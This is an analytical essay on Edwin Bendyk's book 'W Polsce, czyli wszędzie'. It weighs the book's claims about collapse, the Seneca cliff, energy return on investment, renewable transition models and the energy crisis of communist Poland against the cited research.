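# Edwin Bendyk's "W Polsce, czyli wszędzie": its argument about collapse, energy, politics and technology

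## The book, its author and its central claim

*W Polsce, czyli wszędzie. Rzecz o upadku i przyszłości świata* ("In Poland, that is to say everywhere: on the collapse and future of the world") is a 360-page book by the Polish journalist Edwin Bendyk. The cooperative behind the weekly magazine *Polityka* published it in Warsaw in 2020. Bendyk argues that industrial civilization is running into physical limits, that a deep crisis will follow no matter who governs, and that Poland's history helps explain what other countries may go through.

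Bendyk (b. 1965) joined *Polityka* in 1999 and, according to Biennale Warszawa's *Edwin Bendyk*, headed its science section until 2020. That June he became chair of the board of the Stefan Batory Foundation, an independent Polish NGO, replacing Aleksander Smolar, who had held the post for 29 years (Batory Foundation, 2020). He told the Warsaw Business Journal (2021) that he wanted the foundation to ask all citizens about the future of civilization, which is also the book's subject.

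Bendyk's earlier books were mostly about technology and networks. *Zatruta studnia* ("The Poisoned Well", 2002) covered globalization, the internet and terrorism, and *Antymatrix* (2004) covered network science, the surveillance state and network warfare. *Bunt sieci* ("Network Rebellion") followed in 2012. Energy and physical limits are much more prominent in *W Polsce, czyli wszędzie* (2020).

Its title reverses a line by the French playwright Alfred Jarry, who in 1896 set his farce *Ubu Roi* "in Poland, that is to say nowhere". No Polish state existed at the time, because Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the country between them a century before. Bendyk's "everywhere" could mean only that Poland is a normal country whose history belongs to world history. A contributor to a journal discussion by Porter-Szűcs and colleagues (2022) reversed Jarry's line in that sense when discussing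 a different book. Bendyk makes the stronger claim that some things happened early in Poland, above all the energy troubles of the communist state and the rise of Ubu-like politicians, and that others can learn from them. Unlike the first reading, this claim needs evidence that the same mechanism operates in Poland and elsewhere.

This account of Bendyk's argument draws on four sources. The first is a journal report by Ruszkowski (2021), *Informacja o tematyce prac Seminarium Energetycznego Collegium Civitas w roku 2020*, which includes eighteen theses from the book that served as discussion material at an energy seminar in October 2020. The others are the abstract and slides of a talk Bendyk gave in March 2021, a review by Tomasz Sawczuk, and a related essay by Bendyk. Only the theses and Sawczuk's quotations count as evidence of what the book contains.

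### From many crises to one

Bendyk begins with what he calls a perfect storm, in which climate change, biodiversity loss, demographic change, shifts in access to raw materials and energy, cultural and social change, and new technologies are all building up at once. The list combines damage, such as biodiversity loss, with new technology, which is on most accounts at least partly a remedy. Bendyk groups them because they all put pressure on a single system, and he treats climate change itself as a symptom of a deeper problem.

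Bendyk reads Covid-19 in the same way. In the theses, the pandemic is a symptom of the crisis and twilight of a civilization that people have been building since the last great transformation, which an earlier pandemic, the Black Death, opened the way to. Sawczuk (2020), in *Addressing the Complexity*, takes this to mean that the virus is a warning sign rather than the ultimate problem, and that a major crisis was coming anyway. Drawing partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, he adds that the pandemic suits Bendyk's theme because it gave a concrete meaning to talk of a global civilization and made clear that liberal democracy depends on ecological as well as legal conditions.

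Both points are fair, but neither makes Covid-19 a symptom in the sense of being caused by the crisis. The theses don't explain how, say, costlier energy could lead to a new virus. The parallel with the Black Death is also awkward because of the work of Ugo Bardi, the Italian scientist from whom Bendyk takes his main concept. In *A Seneca collapse for the world's human population?* (2018), Bardi separates population collapses caused by predators or microbes from those that follow "overshoot", growth beyond what resources can support for long. He puts the Black Death in the first group. He argues that medieval Europe's food system was not in overshoot, and the population grew back. A pandemic can therefore strike a society that is nowhere near its limits, so Covid-19 is weak evidence that ours is close to them. Bendyk's argument doesn't depend on the pandemic, however, because he thinks the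 crisis was unavoidable anyway.

The argument depends most on its next step, which concerns complexity, meaning the number and interdependence of the technical, economic and political parts that a society has to maintain. Bendyk holds that growing complexity takes more energy and raw materials, even when the growth is in digital services rather than heavy industry, and that this growth eventually meets a barrier. In the theses, he describes the barrier as biophysical, derives it from the laws of thermodynamics, and says that political will cannot change it. In the abstract of his talk, Bendyk (2021) names three signs that the barrier is near: the accelerating loss of biodiversity, the climate crisis, and the increasing capital and energy needed to obtain strategic raw materials.

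He concludes from this that a deep structural crisis is unavoidable. So he tells Polish readers that pushing aside the camp of Jarosław Kaczyński, leader of the then governing party Law and Justice (PiS), will not bring back a golden age, because PiS did not create the barrier.

Bendyk denies that catastrophe is unavoidable. He argues that a society can use the structural crisis to change course through a "Seneca strategy", which means working with the direction of change instead of resisting it. This would require rebuilding the energy system, the economy and politics, which he calls the "Great Transformation". The distinction between crisis and catastrophe allows the book to recommend a response instead of only prophesying, but it also makes the forecast harder to test. The theses give no date for the structural crisis and no threshold that would distinguish it from an ordinary bad decade.

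Bendyk is also more certain in some places than in others. In the theses he presents the barrier as absolute. In the abstract he asks whether more technological, institutional and social innovation can remove the barriers to development, or whether people should accept that they cannot cross these limits and prepare. The question is easier to defend, because thermodynamics guarantees that some limit exists but is not enough on its own to show how far away it is.

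### The Seneca cliff

Bendyk calls the danger the Seneca cliff. The phrase goes back to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who wrote in his 91st letter to Lucilius, after a fire destroyed Lyon, that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid". Solska (2023), in *Antykruchość contra klif Seneki*, also quotes his remarks that a single day can shatter what took long years to build and that an hour is enough to destroy a state. Seneca was thinking of blows from outside, but Bardi took his sentence and looked for a reason why a system might bring a rapid fall on itself.

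Bardi, whom Bendyk's abstract calls an economist, is a physical chemist who taught at the University of Florence. He is also a member of the Club of Rome, the think tank for which a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* in 1972. Calling him an economist is a minor error, but it obscures the fact that the model consists of stocks and flows of energy, with no prices.

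Bardi developed the idea in a 2011 blog post, *The Seneca effect*, which starts from the curve that the geologist Marion King Hubbert drew for American oil production in 1956. Producers take the best deposits first. As they move on to worse ones, profits shrink, investment falls and output declines. The curve is normally a symmetric bell. Bardi reproduced it with a model of two stocks, a resource and the capital that grows by exploiting it. However he varied the constants, output never fell faster than it had risen.

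He then added a third stock, which he called pollution. With R for the resource, C for capital and P for pollution, one can write the model roughly like this:

- dR/dt = −k₁RC
- dC/dt = k₁RC − k₂CP − l₂C
- dP/dt = k₂CP − l₃P

The term k₁RC is production, the rate at which capital turns the resource into more capital. The term k₂CP is what pollution removes from the economy, and the terms with l are losses to the surroundings. In Bardi's sample run, the resource starts at 1 and capital and pollution each start at 0.001, so almost all of the resource is still in the ground.

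The fall is steep because pollution builds up late. Pollution comes from capital, so it cannot accumulate until the economy has grown large. By then the resource is also running down, so the economy takes in less energy while using more to deal with damage. Capital and production shrink together, and the curve drops faster than it climbed. Bardi uses "pollution" broadly, for anything the economy generates that later drains it. His examples include poisoned water, global warming, the Fukushima accident and war.

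The idea comes directly from *The Limits to Growth*. The computer model behind that study, World3, linked population, capital, resources and pollution for the whole planet. In the base scenario of the study's 2004 edition, food and industrial output fall more steeply than they rose. Bardi thought people had disbelieved the study mostly because they could not follow how the model worked, so he built his three stocks as a version small enough to understand as a whole.

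Bardi says that he chose the constants in his sample run to emphasize the effect, and that other constants give the opposite result, a decline slower than the growth. He still calls the cliff a "robust" feature of such models. But Adam Brandt, who tested Hubbert's curve on many oil-producing regions in 2007, found no evidence that decline is generally sharper than growth. Bardi reports this finding himself and gives two answers. Companies can leave a declining region, but they cannot escape a worldwide decline, and oil producers have not yet had to pay for the carbon dioxide they release. These answers are reasonable, but they mean that the best available data, which are regional, cannot test the theory, and nobody has figures for a complete worldwide cycle of oil production.

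His other cases are suggestive and uneven. Rome took about seven centuries to peak and about three to fall, but the population figures are too poor to draw the curve. Soil erosion or a change of climate may have brought down the Maya. Soviet oil output plunged after its peak, then recovered once Russia had joined the world economy. The 2018 paper adds the reindeer of St. Matthew Island, which ate the vegetation faster than it could regrow and crashed from thousands to fewer than fifty. It also includes American horses, whose numbers fell from more than 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The horses are the most instructive case for a reader of Bendyk, because their numbers fell when trucks and tractors replaced them. A steep decline can therefore reflect a successful substitution or a disaster, and the shape of the curve alone does not show which. The same would be true of a steep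 fall in fossil fuel use, where the difference would matter a great deal.

In the model, the effect of a technological innovation depends on which constant it changes. Better extraction methods (a larger k₁) raise total output but make the later fall steeper, while cleaner production (a smaller k₂) makes the curve more symmetric.

### What Bendyk does with the idea

Bendyk greatly broadens the concept of the Seneca cliff. In a passage of the book that Sawczuk quotes, it is the moment when "the forces of social and physical entropy" overcome people's ability to reproduce the material and cultural foundations of their civilization. In the 2021 abstract, it is the moment when a civilization's complexity nears or passes the point beyond which any further growth runs into hard biophysical limits.

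Bardi uses the cliff to describe a curve that rises slowly and falls fast, whereas Bendyk uses it to mean a threshold, and neither of his definitions mentions speed. Bendyk is also describing the fall of something different. One can count barrels of oil or reindeer and check whether they declined faster than they grew, but there is no agreed unit for the complexity of a civilization, still less for "social entropy".

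Bardi had already raised this possibility. He let the capital stock represent a whole civilization and suggested adding a stock of bureaucracy, which would act just as pollution does. He noted that this would bring the model closer to the theory of Joseph Tainter, who explains the fall of civilizations by complexity whose burdens come to outweigh its benefits. But he mentioned this extension only in passing and remained cautious about it. In *A new blog dedicated to Seneca Effect* (2016), he wrote that nothing in the laws of thermodynamics makes ruin faster than growth. He suspected that the explanation had to do with complexity and with how a system's parts connect, and admitted that quantifying this "may take some work".

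Bendyk tends to merge two claims, that growth has physical limits and that societies fall quickly once they reach those limits. Thermodynamics can support the first, but the second needs a separate argument about feedbacks, and by Bardi's own account that argument was unfinished. Bendyk's broader version is best taken as a hypothesis that Bardi's model makes plausible, not as a result of the model.

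Bendyk's refusal to equate crisis with catastrophe is better supported, at least as a reading of Bardi. According to the publisher's summary of Bardi's *The Seneca Effect* (2017), which followed from the blog posts, the book's practical advice is that people who want to avoid collapse should embrace change rather than fight it. Solska likewise reports that Bardi thinks the break-up of a structure can clear the way for a better one.

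### A voyage or an argument

Sawczuk called the book inspiring and thoughtful but had trouble saying how its parts fit together. Bendyk moves between the Anthropocene, degrowth, the self, the future of capitalism and Latour's political theory. One chapter deals with the sexuality of the West, and Sawczuk could not easily see what it had to do with the energy sector of late communist Poland. Bendyk likes to call himself a "cogni-voyageur", and Sawczuk wrote that at such points the book "resembles more of an intellectual voyage than a disciplined argument".

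Bendyk ranges so widely because, he argues, the problems are entangled, and anyone who handles them one at a time will get them wrong. Everyone can agree that greenhouse gas emissions should be cut, but there is no single way to do it, because each way has to fit particular social, economic, technological and political conditions. In the theses, he asks readers to consider all the participants and connections in the situation, since an opponent may later turn out to be the best ally. In the 2021 abstract, he concedes that a full analysis would require an interdisciplinary team.

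The defence works for part of the book. Energy, public finances and elections do affect one another; a rise in fuel prices, for example, can cost a government votes and stall a reform. But the defence doesn't justify every connection, because even if everything affects everything else, an author has to show which links are strong enough to matter. Sawczuk complains that Bendyk sometimes doesn't do this. Bendyk's habit of connecting subjects freely also predates the theory. Reviewing *Zatruta studnia*, Stankiewicz (2007) had already found its essays closer to journalism than to popular science, with a point of view that shifted freely from the global to the local and the personal.

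The energy specialists and social scientists at the October 2020 seminar had fewer objections. Ruszkowski reports that most speakers agreed with the theses and only added to them or made them more precise. This is some evidence that an informed audience did not find the argument eccentric, but the seminar was a weak test. Its host was Collegium Civitas, the Warsaw university where Bendyk had founded a Centre for Future Studies in 2010, and the participants were discussing a selection on energy and climate, the part of the book where the links are easiest to trace.

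## The energy figures and models behind the warning

Getting energy takes energy. Oil companies burn fuel to drill, pump and refine, and factories use heat and electricity to make solar panels. Energy return on energy invested (EROEI), which many researchers shorten to EROI, is the usable energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it.

If a source delivers an amount of energy E, obtaining it takes E/EROEI of energy. The rest, E − E/EROEI, is the net energy society can use for everything else. As a share of the total, it is 1 − 1/EROEI.

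| EROEI | Net share | Energy to produce per unit of net energy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 |

When energy return on investment (EROI) falls from 20 to 10, society loses only about a twentieth of its net energy and can make up the loss by producing 6% more. When EROI falls from 5 to 2, society loses three eighths of its net energy and would have to produce 60% more to get it back.

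Researchers call the steep end of this curve the "net energy cliff". The curve relates net energy to EROEI, so it shows how little net energy a low ratio would leave, but not whether or when the ratio will get that low. The Seneca cliff, by contrast, describes a decline over time.

### Energy and economic growth

In the theses that Ruszkowski printed, Bendyk writes that energy use per head rose almost fourfold between 1820 and 2018. This is plausible if the 1820 figure includes firewood and other traditional fuels, which supplied most energy then. Counting only coal and later commercial fuels would make the increase far larger. A fourfold rise over 198 years averages about 0.7% a year. It confirms that industrial growth took a lot of energy, which hardly anyone disputes, but an average over two centuries cannot show whether the relationship between growth and energy use has changed recently.

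Bendyk writes that between 2005 and 2016 each additional 1% of world GDP raised energy use by 0.96%, so global statistics show no decoupling of growth from energy use. Decoupling can be relative, when energy use grows more slowly than GDP, or absolute, when energy use stays flat or falls while GDP rises. At Bendyk's rate, doubling world GDP would require about 95% more energy, which is almost no decoupling.

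The theses give no source or method for the 0.96, and it looks too high. According to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2025*, world energy demand grew by an average of 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2023, while the world economy grew by roughly 3% a year. In 2024 demand grew by 2.2% and the economy by 3.2%, or about 0.7% more energy for each 1% of growth. Energy demand is therefore growing more slowly than GDP, which is relative decoupling, though the gap was narrower in 2024. Because demand is still rising, there is no sign of absolute decoupling for the world as a whole, and Bendyk's argument would have been stronger if he had limited it to that point.

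Emissions have to be considered separately from energy demand, because some energy sources emit very little. According to the same review, energy-related carbon dioxide emissions rose by 0.8% in 2024, much less than energy demand, but still reached a record. Bendyk writes that greenhouse gas emissions grow in proportion to fossil fuel use, cement production and deforestation. That is close to true by definition, and it doesn't establish whether fossil fuel use has to grow as fast as GDP. He adds that planned investment in oil, gas and coal over the next two decades is many times what is planned for renewables. That claim now looks outdated, since the agency estimated 2025 investment at about $2.2 trillion in clean energy, a broad category that includes grids, nuclear power and efficiency, and $1.1 trillion in fossil fuels.

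An argument by Parrique (2025) supports Bendyk's pessimism better than these figures do. In *A response to the Financial Times*, he argues that lowering an economy's total environmental footprint is much harder than lowering its greenhouse gas emissions alone, and compares the task to a Rubik's Cube, where one has to solve all the colours together. Bendyk's barrier also includes biodiversity and raw materials, so even a rapid fall in emissions would not refute him.

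### Does a digital economy use more energy?

Bendyk calls the post-industrial economy "hyper-industrial" because he thinks digital growth raises energy use. As evidence, he cites calculations from the 1980s that put energy use at 77,000 kcal per person per day in an industrial economy and 230,000 in a post-industrial one. Those amounts are equivalent to constant power use of 3.7 and 11 kilowatts per person.

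The two numbers are almost certainly older than he thinks. Cook (1971), in *The Flow of Energy in an Industrial Society*, gave 77,000 for "industrial man" (England in 1875) and 230,000 for "technological man" (the United States in 1970). Cambel (1970), in *Impact of energy demands*, had put the average American's daily use at a similar level, about 200,000 calories (kilocalories, in today's usage). The higher figure thus describes the United States before the personal computer existed, so it cannot support a claim about digital economies.

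Later figures don't support Bendyk much either. The historian Ian Morris, whose data appear alongside Cook's article in slides from the Hoover Institution (2023), also uses about 230,000 kcal for the United States in 2000. Morris partly builds on Cook, so his figure is not an independent check. Still, if it is roughly right, American energy use per head was about the same after three decades of computers and expanding services. Imports may explain some of this, since the American total leaves out the energy foreign factories use to make goods for Americans. The comparison gives little support to the expectation that a service economy would need far less energy, but it doesn't show that digital growth pushes energy use up.

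In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total. Electricity is about a fifth of the energy that final users consume, so data centres' share of all energy was well below 1%. Their electricity use was growing by about 12% a year, and the agency expected it to more than double by 2030. Bendyk is right that computing has a large enough physical footprint to matter and that it is growing fast, but it is still too small to explain why world energy demand keeps rising.

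Bendyk could reply that the main effects are indirect. Digital tools make other activities more efficient, and activities that become cheaper tend to expand, which uses up part of the energy saved. *Emerging consensus on net energy paves the way*, a 2023 position paper by Delannoy, Auzanneau and colleagues, reports that typical estimates of this rebound effect for whole economies are above 50%, meaning that more than half of the expected saving is lost. Total energy use rises only if the rebound exceeds 100%, so "over 50%" does not establish an effect as strong as Bendyk's argument needs.

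### Bonaiuti's "involuntary degrowth"

Bendyk takes from Mauro Bonaiuti, an economist at the University of Turin, the claim that rich economies have already begun to break down. According to the theses, Bonaiuti examined the United States, Japan and the European Union and found "involuntary degrowth", which Bendyk explains as a system decomposing rather than merely slowing down.

Bonaiuti (2017), in *Are we entering the age of involuntary degrowth?*, used the growth of total factor productivity from 1750 to 2015 as an indicator of the returns on innovation. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. He found three cycles, one for each industrial revolution, within a longer wave that began in England around 1750, peaked in the United States in the 1930s and then declined. Information technology did not reverse the decline. P2P Foundation's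 *Impact of Resource Depletion on the Economy* quotes a summary by the journalist Nafeez Ahmed, according to which the productivity gains of the third industrial revolution disappeared after eight years. Europe, Japan and the United States had all apparently passed the threshold of declining returns before the early 1970s.

Bonaiuti uses "involuntary degrowth" to mean declining marginal returns, where each further effort brings less than the one before. Such an economy can keep growing. If productivity growth slows from 2% to 1% a year, productivity still doubles, but in 70 years instead of 35. Bonaiuti thinks the trend could threaten existing institutions, but his data show a slowdown, and "decomposition" is an interpretation of it.

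The link to energy is also weaker than it looks. *The Age of Declining Returns*, an earlier conference paper by Bonaiuti (2014), gives an EROEI for crude oil of about 100 in 1930, 25 in the 1970s and 10 to 20 at the time of writing. By the formula above, the net share fell from 99% to 96% and then to between 90% and 95%. This loss of four to nine percentage points over eighty years seems too small for the quantity of net energy alone to explain much of the slowdown. Costlier extraction could also do harm by raising prices, but that would need separate evidence.

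Bonaiuti himself offers another explanation for slowing growth. The same addition to an economy's capital is a smaller percentage increase when the existing stock is larger, so growth rates would fall as countries get richer even if energy were plentiful. He also points out that median American family income more than doubled between 1947 and 1973 but rose by 22% from 1973 to 2004. That difference partly reflects how Americans divided the gains, as well as their size.

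Other economists accept the slowdown without tracing it to energy. Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, calls it a "Great Stagnation" and associates it with declines in entrepreneurship, innovation and research productivity. He uses the slowdown to argue against the degrowth movement, which he thinks has failed to notice that the West is already in a state resembling degrowth.

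In 2014, Bonaiuti left open whether solar power could sustain a further jump in social complexity. He put the EROEI of silicon solar panels at 12 to 15 and that of cadmium telluride panels at 30 to 40. Bendyk is more certain in his theses, where he states that neither nuclear power nor renewables offer such a jump at their present stage of development.

### The Valladolid model

The second study matters more to the book because it concerns the obvious remedy, a global green energy transition. Bendyk reports that researchers at the University of Valladolid tested such a transition up to 2060. Combining it with continued growth, which he calls "green modernization", may lead to an energy trap and a fall from an energy cliff. In an energy trap, total energy production rises while net energy falls, because building the new system uses more energy than the increase.

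The theses don't name the paper, but the university, the date and the vocabulary match a 2019 article by Capellán-Pérez, de Castro and Miguel González, *Dynamic Energy Return on Energy Investment (EROI) and material requirements*. They used MEDEAS, a computer model of the world's economy, energy and environment. They estimated from published studies how many kilograms of each material a megawatt of solar or wind capacity needs, and multiplied this by the energy it takes to produce each kilogram. They then added grids, storage and the spare capacity a system needs when sun and wind are unreliable.

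MEDEAS counts the energy used to build a power plant at the beginning, when it is actually used, and the electricity as the plant produces it over the following decades. Most earlier studies spread the energy invested in a plant evenly over its lifetime. The model then computes an EROEI for the whole energy system at each moment and raises energy demand enough to keep net energy at the level society wants.

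All three scenarios assume green growth. GDP per head rises by 1.4% a year and population by 0.4%, efficiency improves twice as fast as in the past, and mineral recycling reaches 85% by 2060. The scenarios differ in how much of the world's electricity comes from renewables by 2060. The system's EROEI starts at about 12 in 2015.

| Renewable share of electricity in 2060 | System EROEI in 2060 | Extra energy demand caused by the lower EROEI |
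|---|---|---|
| About 50% | About 10 | 2% |
| About 75% | About 5 | 11% |
| About 100% | About 5, after a low of about 3 around 2055 | About 35% at the peak |

A rough calculation gives a figure close to the 35%. A ratio of 12 leaves a net share of 92%, and the low point of 3.2 leaves 69%. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.33, so the system has to produce about a third more to deliver the same net energy. The ratio recovers after 2055 because construction slows. New capacity accounts for more than 70% of the energy invested in solar and wind, and once the panels and turbines are built, society only has to maintain and replace them.

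The model also tracks minerals. In at least one scenario, the new technologies would need more tellurium, indium, tin, silver and gallium by 2060 than today's reserves contain. Reserves are only what companies can profitably extract now, so they can grow. But for tellurium and indium, demand exceeds even the larger estimates of total resources. However, shortages don't slow anything down in the model.

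Capellán-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their EROEI values for individual renewable technologies are at the low end of the literature. When they ignored intermittency and treated all renewable electricity as available on demand, the lowest system EROEI was 6 instead of 3. They argue that other choices make their results too optimistic, because they held the EROEI of fossil fuels constant, assumed very high recycling rates and left out much of the energy needed to distribute energy. It is hard to say which set of errors is larger.

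Bendyk contrasts green modernization with controlled degrowth, a planned and accepted reduction of production and consumption. But all three scenarios in this article assume growth, so they cannot show that a shrinking economy would avoid the trap. Bendyk seems aware of this, because he writes that Europe would have to secure its energy supply on either path.

Bardi had worked on the same problem with two co-authors. Their earlier model, in *The sower's way* (Sgouridis, Csala and Bardi, 2016), also counts the energy spent on construction up front. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues say it was designed to find how fast solar and wind should grow to decarbonize the system and still provide a given amount of net energy per person. So Bardi, who invented the Seneca cliff, was looking for a pace at which the transition could work.

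### Measuring fossil fuels and renewables at the same stage

Renewables looked so poor partly because studies measured energy at different stages. Primary energy is what comes out of the ground, such as crude oil. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as petrol or electricity. Useful energy is the motion, light or heat that an engine, lamp or heater produces from final energy. Studies often compared the primary energy of fossil fuels with the final energy of renewable electricity, which leaves out the energy used to refine and transport the fossil fuels.

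Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019), in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*, note that published energy-return ratios for oil, coal and gas are typically above 25, measured at the primary stage. According to The Ecologist's *Fossil fuels and energy investment*, they found a ratio of roughly 6 for finished fuels, and possibly as low as 3 for electricity from fossil fuels. They warned that fossil fuels themselves were heading for a net energy cliff, but thought a move to renewables might halt or reverse the decline.

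In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels* (2024), Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues extended the comparison to useful energy. Fossil fuels had a ratio of about 8.5 at the final stage in 2020 but only 3.5 at the useful stage, because engines and other devices that burn fuel waste much of its energy. Electric devices waste less, so renewable electricity needs a final-stage EROEI of only about 4.6 to provide as much net useful energy as the average fossil fuel mix. The requirement is 2.4 for road transport and 14.3 for low-temperature heating, where burning gas is already efficient.

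The lowest published estimates for wind and solar in the review they used exceed 4.6. The main result also holds with earlier estimates by de Castro and Capellán-Pérez, two of the three Valladolid authors. The comparison overstates the EROEI of fossil fuels by leaving out the energy that goes into oil rigs, refineries and other equipment, but life-cycle studies of renewables can also miss some inputs. One study they cite found 13% to 33% more energy use with a fuller method. A 33% increase would cut a technology's EROEI by a quarter.

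Lloyd-Hurwitz, Khandoker and Reedman (2025) reach a similar conclusion for Australia's electricity system in *A system-wide Energy Return on Investment (EROI) approach to Australia's renewables transition*. They project an EROEI of around 10 throughout the transition, with storage included. But they spread the energy invested in each plant over its years of use, so their results could not show the temporary dip that the Valladolid model produces. They also leave out fuels that transport and industry burn directly.

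These findings are strong evidence against the view that a renewable system must leave society with much less energy, but they don't rule out an energy trap during construction. Delannoy and colleagues, including Aramendia and Charles Hall, who coined the term EROI, expect that building renewables quickly and on a large scale will probably lower the system's EROI for a time. Some years of tighter energy supply on the way to a workable system would be a real problem, but a much smaller one than the end of industrial civilization.

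### From a low ratio to a collapse

Predicting collapse from a low EROEI requires knowing the minimum a society needs. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues cite studies that put this minimum at 10 to 15 for an advanced industrial society, and on that basis they label ratios below 10 "dangerous" and below 5 "very dangerous". They also cite an estimate that Britain's ratio, measured in a comparable way, fell from 17 in 2000 to 9 in 2012. That is "dangerous" on their scale, yet Britain still ran hospitals and universities. Lloyd-Hurwitz and colleagues call the idea of a minimum EROEI "problematic and poorly quantified" and give the usual estimates as 3 to 10. A threshold derived from economies that get most of their energy by burning fuel may also be too high for one that runs mainly on electricity and wastes less energy.

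The Valladolid model does not contain a collapse either. In the 100% scenario, the energy system produces about a third more and the economy continues to function. Capellán-Pérez and colleagues think that such a sharp fall would in reality bring the system down, and they list the model's omission of this effect as one of its limitations. Bendyk's fall from the cliff is therefore an inference from disputed thresholds, although he says only that the transition "may" lead there.

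Conventional models can instead understate energy constraints. Delannoy and colleagues criticize most of the models behind climate policy, with the exception of MEDEAS, for assuming that scarcer or costlier energy has little or no effect on growth. A smooth transition in a model that makes this assumption is poor evidence that no energy constraint exists. They think a transition can be too slow to meet climate targets or so fast that construction takes energy society needs for other things. Delay narrows the range of speeds between these limits, while lower energy demand makes the transition easier.

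The size of this constraint depends on how fast countries build, what they build and how much energy they want to use. It does not establish when a collapse would happen. Even the low point around 2055 in the Valladolid model results from aiming for fully renewable electricity by 2060, and a different target year would move it.

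## What Polish history and politics are used to show

Bendyk uses the Polish People's Republic (PRL), the communist state that ended in 1989, to show what can happen to an economy when producing energy takes too much energy. According to Sawczuk, who summarizes this part of the book, the PRL depended on coal and put off reform, so its energy sector became less efficient and needed more and more energy to keep producing. At one point as much as 40% of the country's energy output went into producing more energy and food. The economy's failure was one reason the regime fell. Bendyk fears that the world could follow the same course if it starts the energy transition too late, when the old system no longer yields enough surplus to build a new one.

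### The 40% figure

Sawczuk gives no source for the 40%, and the theses don't mention it. The figure includes food, so it isn't an EROEI value. If the whole 40% had gone into producing energy, the EROEI would have been 2.5, which is on the steep part of the net energy curve. Leaving out food would raise the ratio, but the size of the increase depends on food's share, which isn't known.

In *Energy Use in Poland, 1970-1991*, Meyers, Schipper and Salay (1993) rearranged Polish statistics to show which sectors used the energy. In 1991 industry used 42% of final energy, the energy that reaches final users. The fuel and power industry accounted for about 20% of industrial use and the food industry for about 10%, so together they used around 12% of all final energy, or 14% with state farms. The same calculation gives about 10% for 1980, when the crisis was beginning. Coal mining alone used less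 than 2% of final energy in 1991.

These numbers leave out the energy used to make steel and machinery for the mines, which could be considerable. They also leave out the heat that power stations and other plants lose when they turn coal into electricity or other products. About three quarters of Poland's energy went through such plants, which lost 32% of it in 1990. Counting those losses brings the total to roughly 35%, close to Bendyk's 40%. But any country that makes its electricity from coal loses most of the heat, so if Bendyk's figure includes conversion losses, it does little to explain why Poland's economy in particular failed.

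The claim of a steady decline in efficiency is also doubtful, at least for power stations. Meyers and colleagues report that power stations turned 31.6% of the energy in their fuel into electricity in 1970 and 36.7% in 1991. The mines may have been getting worse. Country Studies' *Structure of the Economy* describes them as quite inefficient by Western European standards and says the government set output targets without regard to profitability. The problem is hard to quantify because, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), no reliable data exist on state support for coal mining before 1990.

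There is much better evidence that the PRL wasted energy after producing it. In 1989 Poland used three to seven times as much energy per dollar of GDP as West Germany, depending on the currency conversion. Planners set energy prices to suit their output goals, and most people with district heating paid by floor area and couldn't turn it down. This inefficiency was serious, but it differs from the one Bendyk describes, because a country can waste energy that was easy to obtain.

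### Debt, planning and politics

The economic historian Kaliński (2021), in *Kryzys gospodarczy w latach 1979-1982 zwiastunem upadku PRL*, blames the 1979–1982 crisis mostly on central planning and the policies of Edward Gierek, who led the communist party in the 1970s. Gierek borrowed from the West to build factories, expecting their exports to repay the loans. Builders couldn't keep up with the number of projects, and exports stayed too low. Poland's debt to capitalist countries rose from $8.4 billion in 1975 to $16 billion in 1978 and more than $26 billion in 1982. By 1979 the payments due were larger than the export earnings meant to cover them. Poland then ran short of imported materials, and factories stood partly idle. By Kaliński's yearly figures, national income fell by about 24% between 1978 and 1982.

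Energy is part of this account. Kaliński writes that the economy used more and more fuel and energy per unit of income, and that irregular fuel deliveries to power stations led to power cuts. Yet according to Meyers and colleagues, Poland was a net exporter of electricity from 1970 to 1986. It also sold coal abroad to earn hard currency, and in the 1980s the government rationed consumption at home partly to keep exports up. These exports suggest that debt was part of the reason energy was short, since a country with large debts might well export fuel that its own factories needed, while one that barely had enough energy to run its own energy sector would be unlikely to export any.

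The order of events fits this better too. Energy use grew by 3.2% a year until 1979, when investment was already falling. Energy use dropped sharply in 1981, which Meyers and colleagues attribute to political turmoil. Nuti, in *Poland*, likewise dates the change from "modest decline to catastrophic collapse" to the period after August 1980, when strikes forced the government to accept the independent trade union Solidarity.

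Others give politics even more weight. The Polish economist Beksiak (1983), in *The Economic Crisis in Poland*, thought the crisis was perhaps mainly socio-political. Country Studies' *After the Fall of Communism* calls the deepening economic crisis the proximate cause of the regime's fall in 1989, but adds that the Soviet Union was no longer likely to intervene by then. The economy had already been in trouble for ten years, so the Soviet change better explains why the regime fell when it did. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Road to Socialism and Back* (2023) traces the shortages and waste to planners' lack of knowledge, control and incentives. That conclusion is predictable from a free-market think tank, but Kaliński reaches much the same view from economic statistics.

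Poland's economy after 1989 is probably the best test of whether the cost of obtaining energy was the main thing holding the PRL back. Poland went on burning mostly coal, yet over the next quarter of a century or so its GDP grew about two and a half times while its primary energy use hardly changed. Some of this came from the closure of heavy industry and from importing goods that took a lot of energy to make. But if energy costs had been the main constraint, new prices and new owners shouldn't have helped nearly this much. The evidence supports little more than Sawczuk's claim that the energy sector was "one reason" for the PRL's fall.

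### Can one country stand for the world?

Poland also had help from outside. When General Wojciech Jaruzelski imposed martial law in December 1981, an International Monetary Fund representative was in Warsaw to discuss Polish membership. Komornicka (2024), in *Epilogue and Conclusion*, interprets martial law partly as a last attempt to separate Poland from the West, and argues that the ties were already too deep for any political decision to break. Western creditors could ease or worsen the crisis, and Nuti thought a credit lifeline in the spring of 1981 would have made it less severe. After 1989 Western governments cancelled about half of Poland's debt to them, and Poland later joined the European Union and received its funds.

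In a worldwide energy shortage, the world would have no outside lender to rescue it. This makes Bendyk's warning more serious, but it also makes Poland a poor model for such a crisis. Much of the Polish crisis was a shortage of dollars, and the world can't run out of foreign currency. Nor does the world have one planning office whose mistakes affect every factory at once. The political part of the story might carry over, in which a government keeps postponing a difficult reform and has fewer resources for it every year. That can happen in many countries, with or without a falling EROEI.

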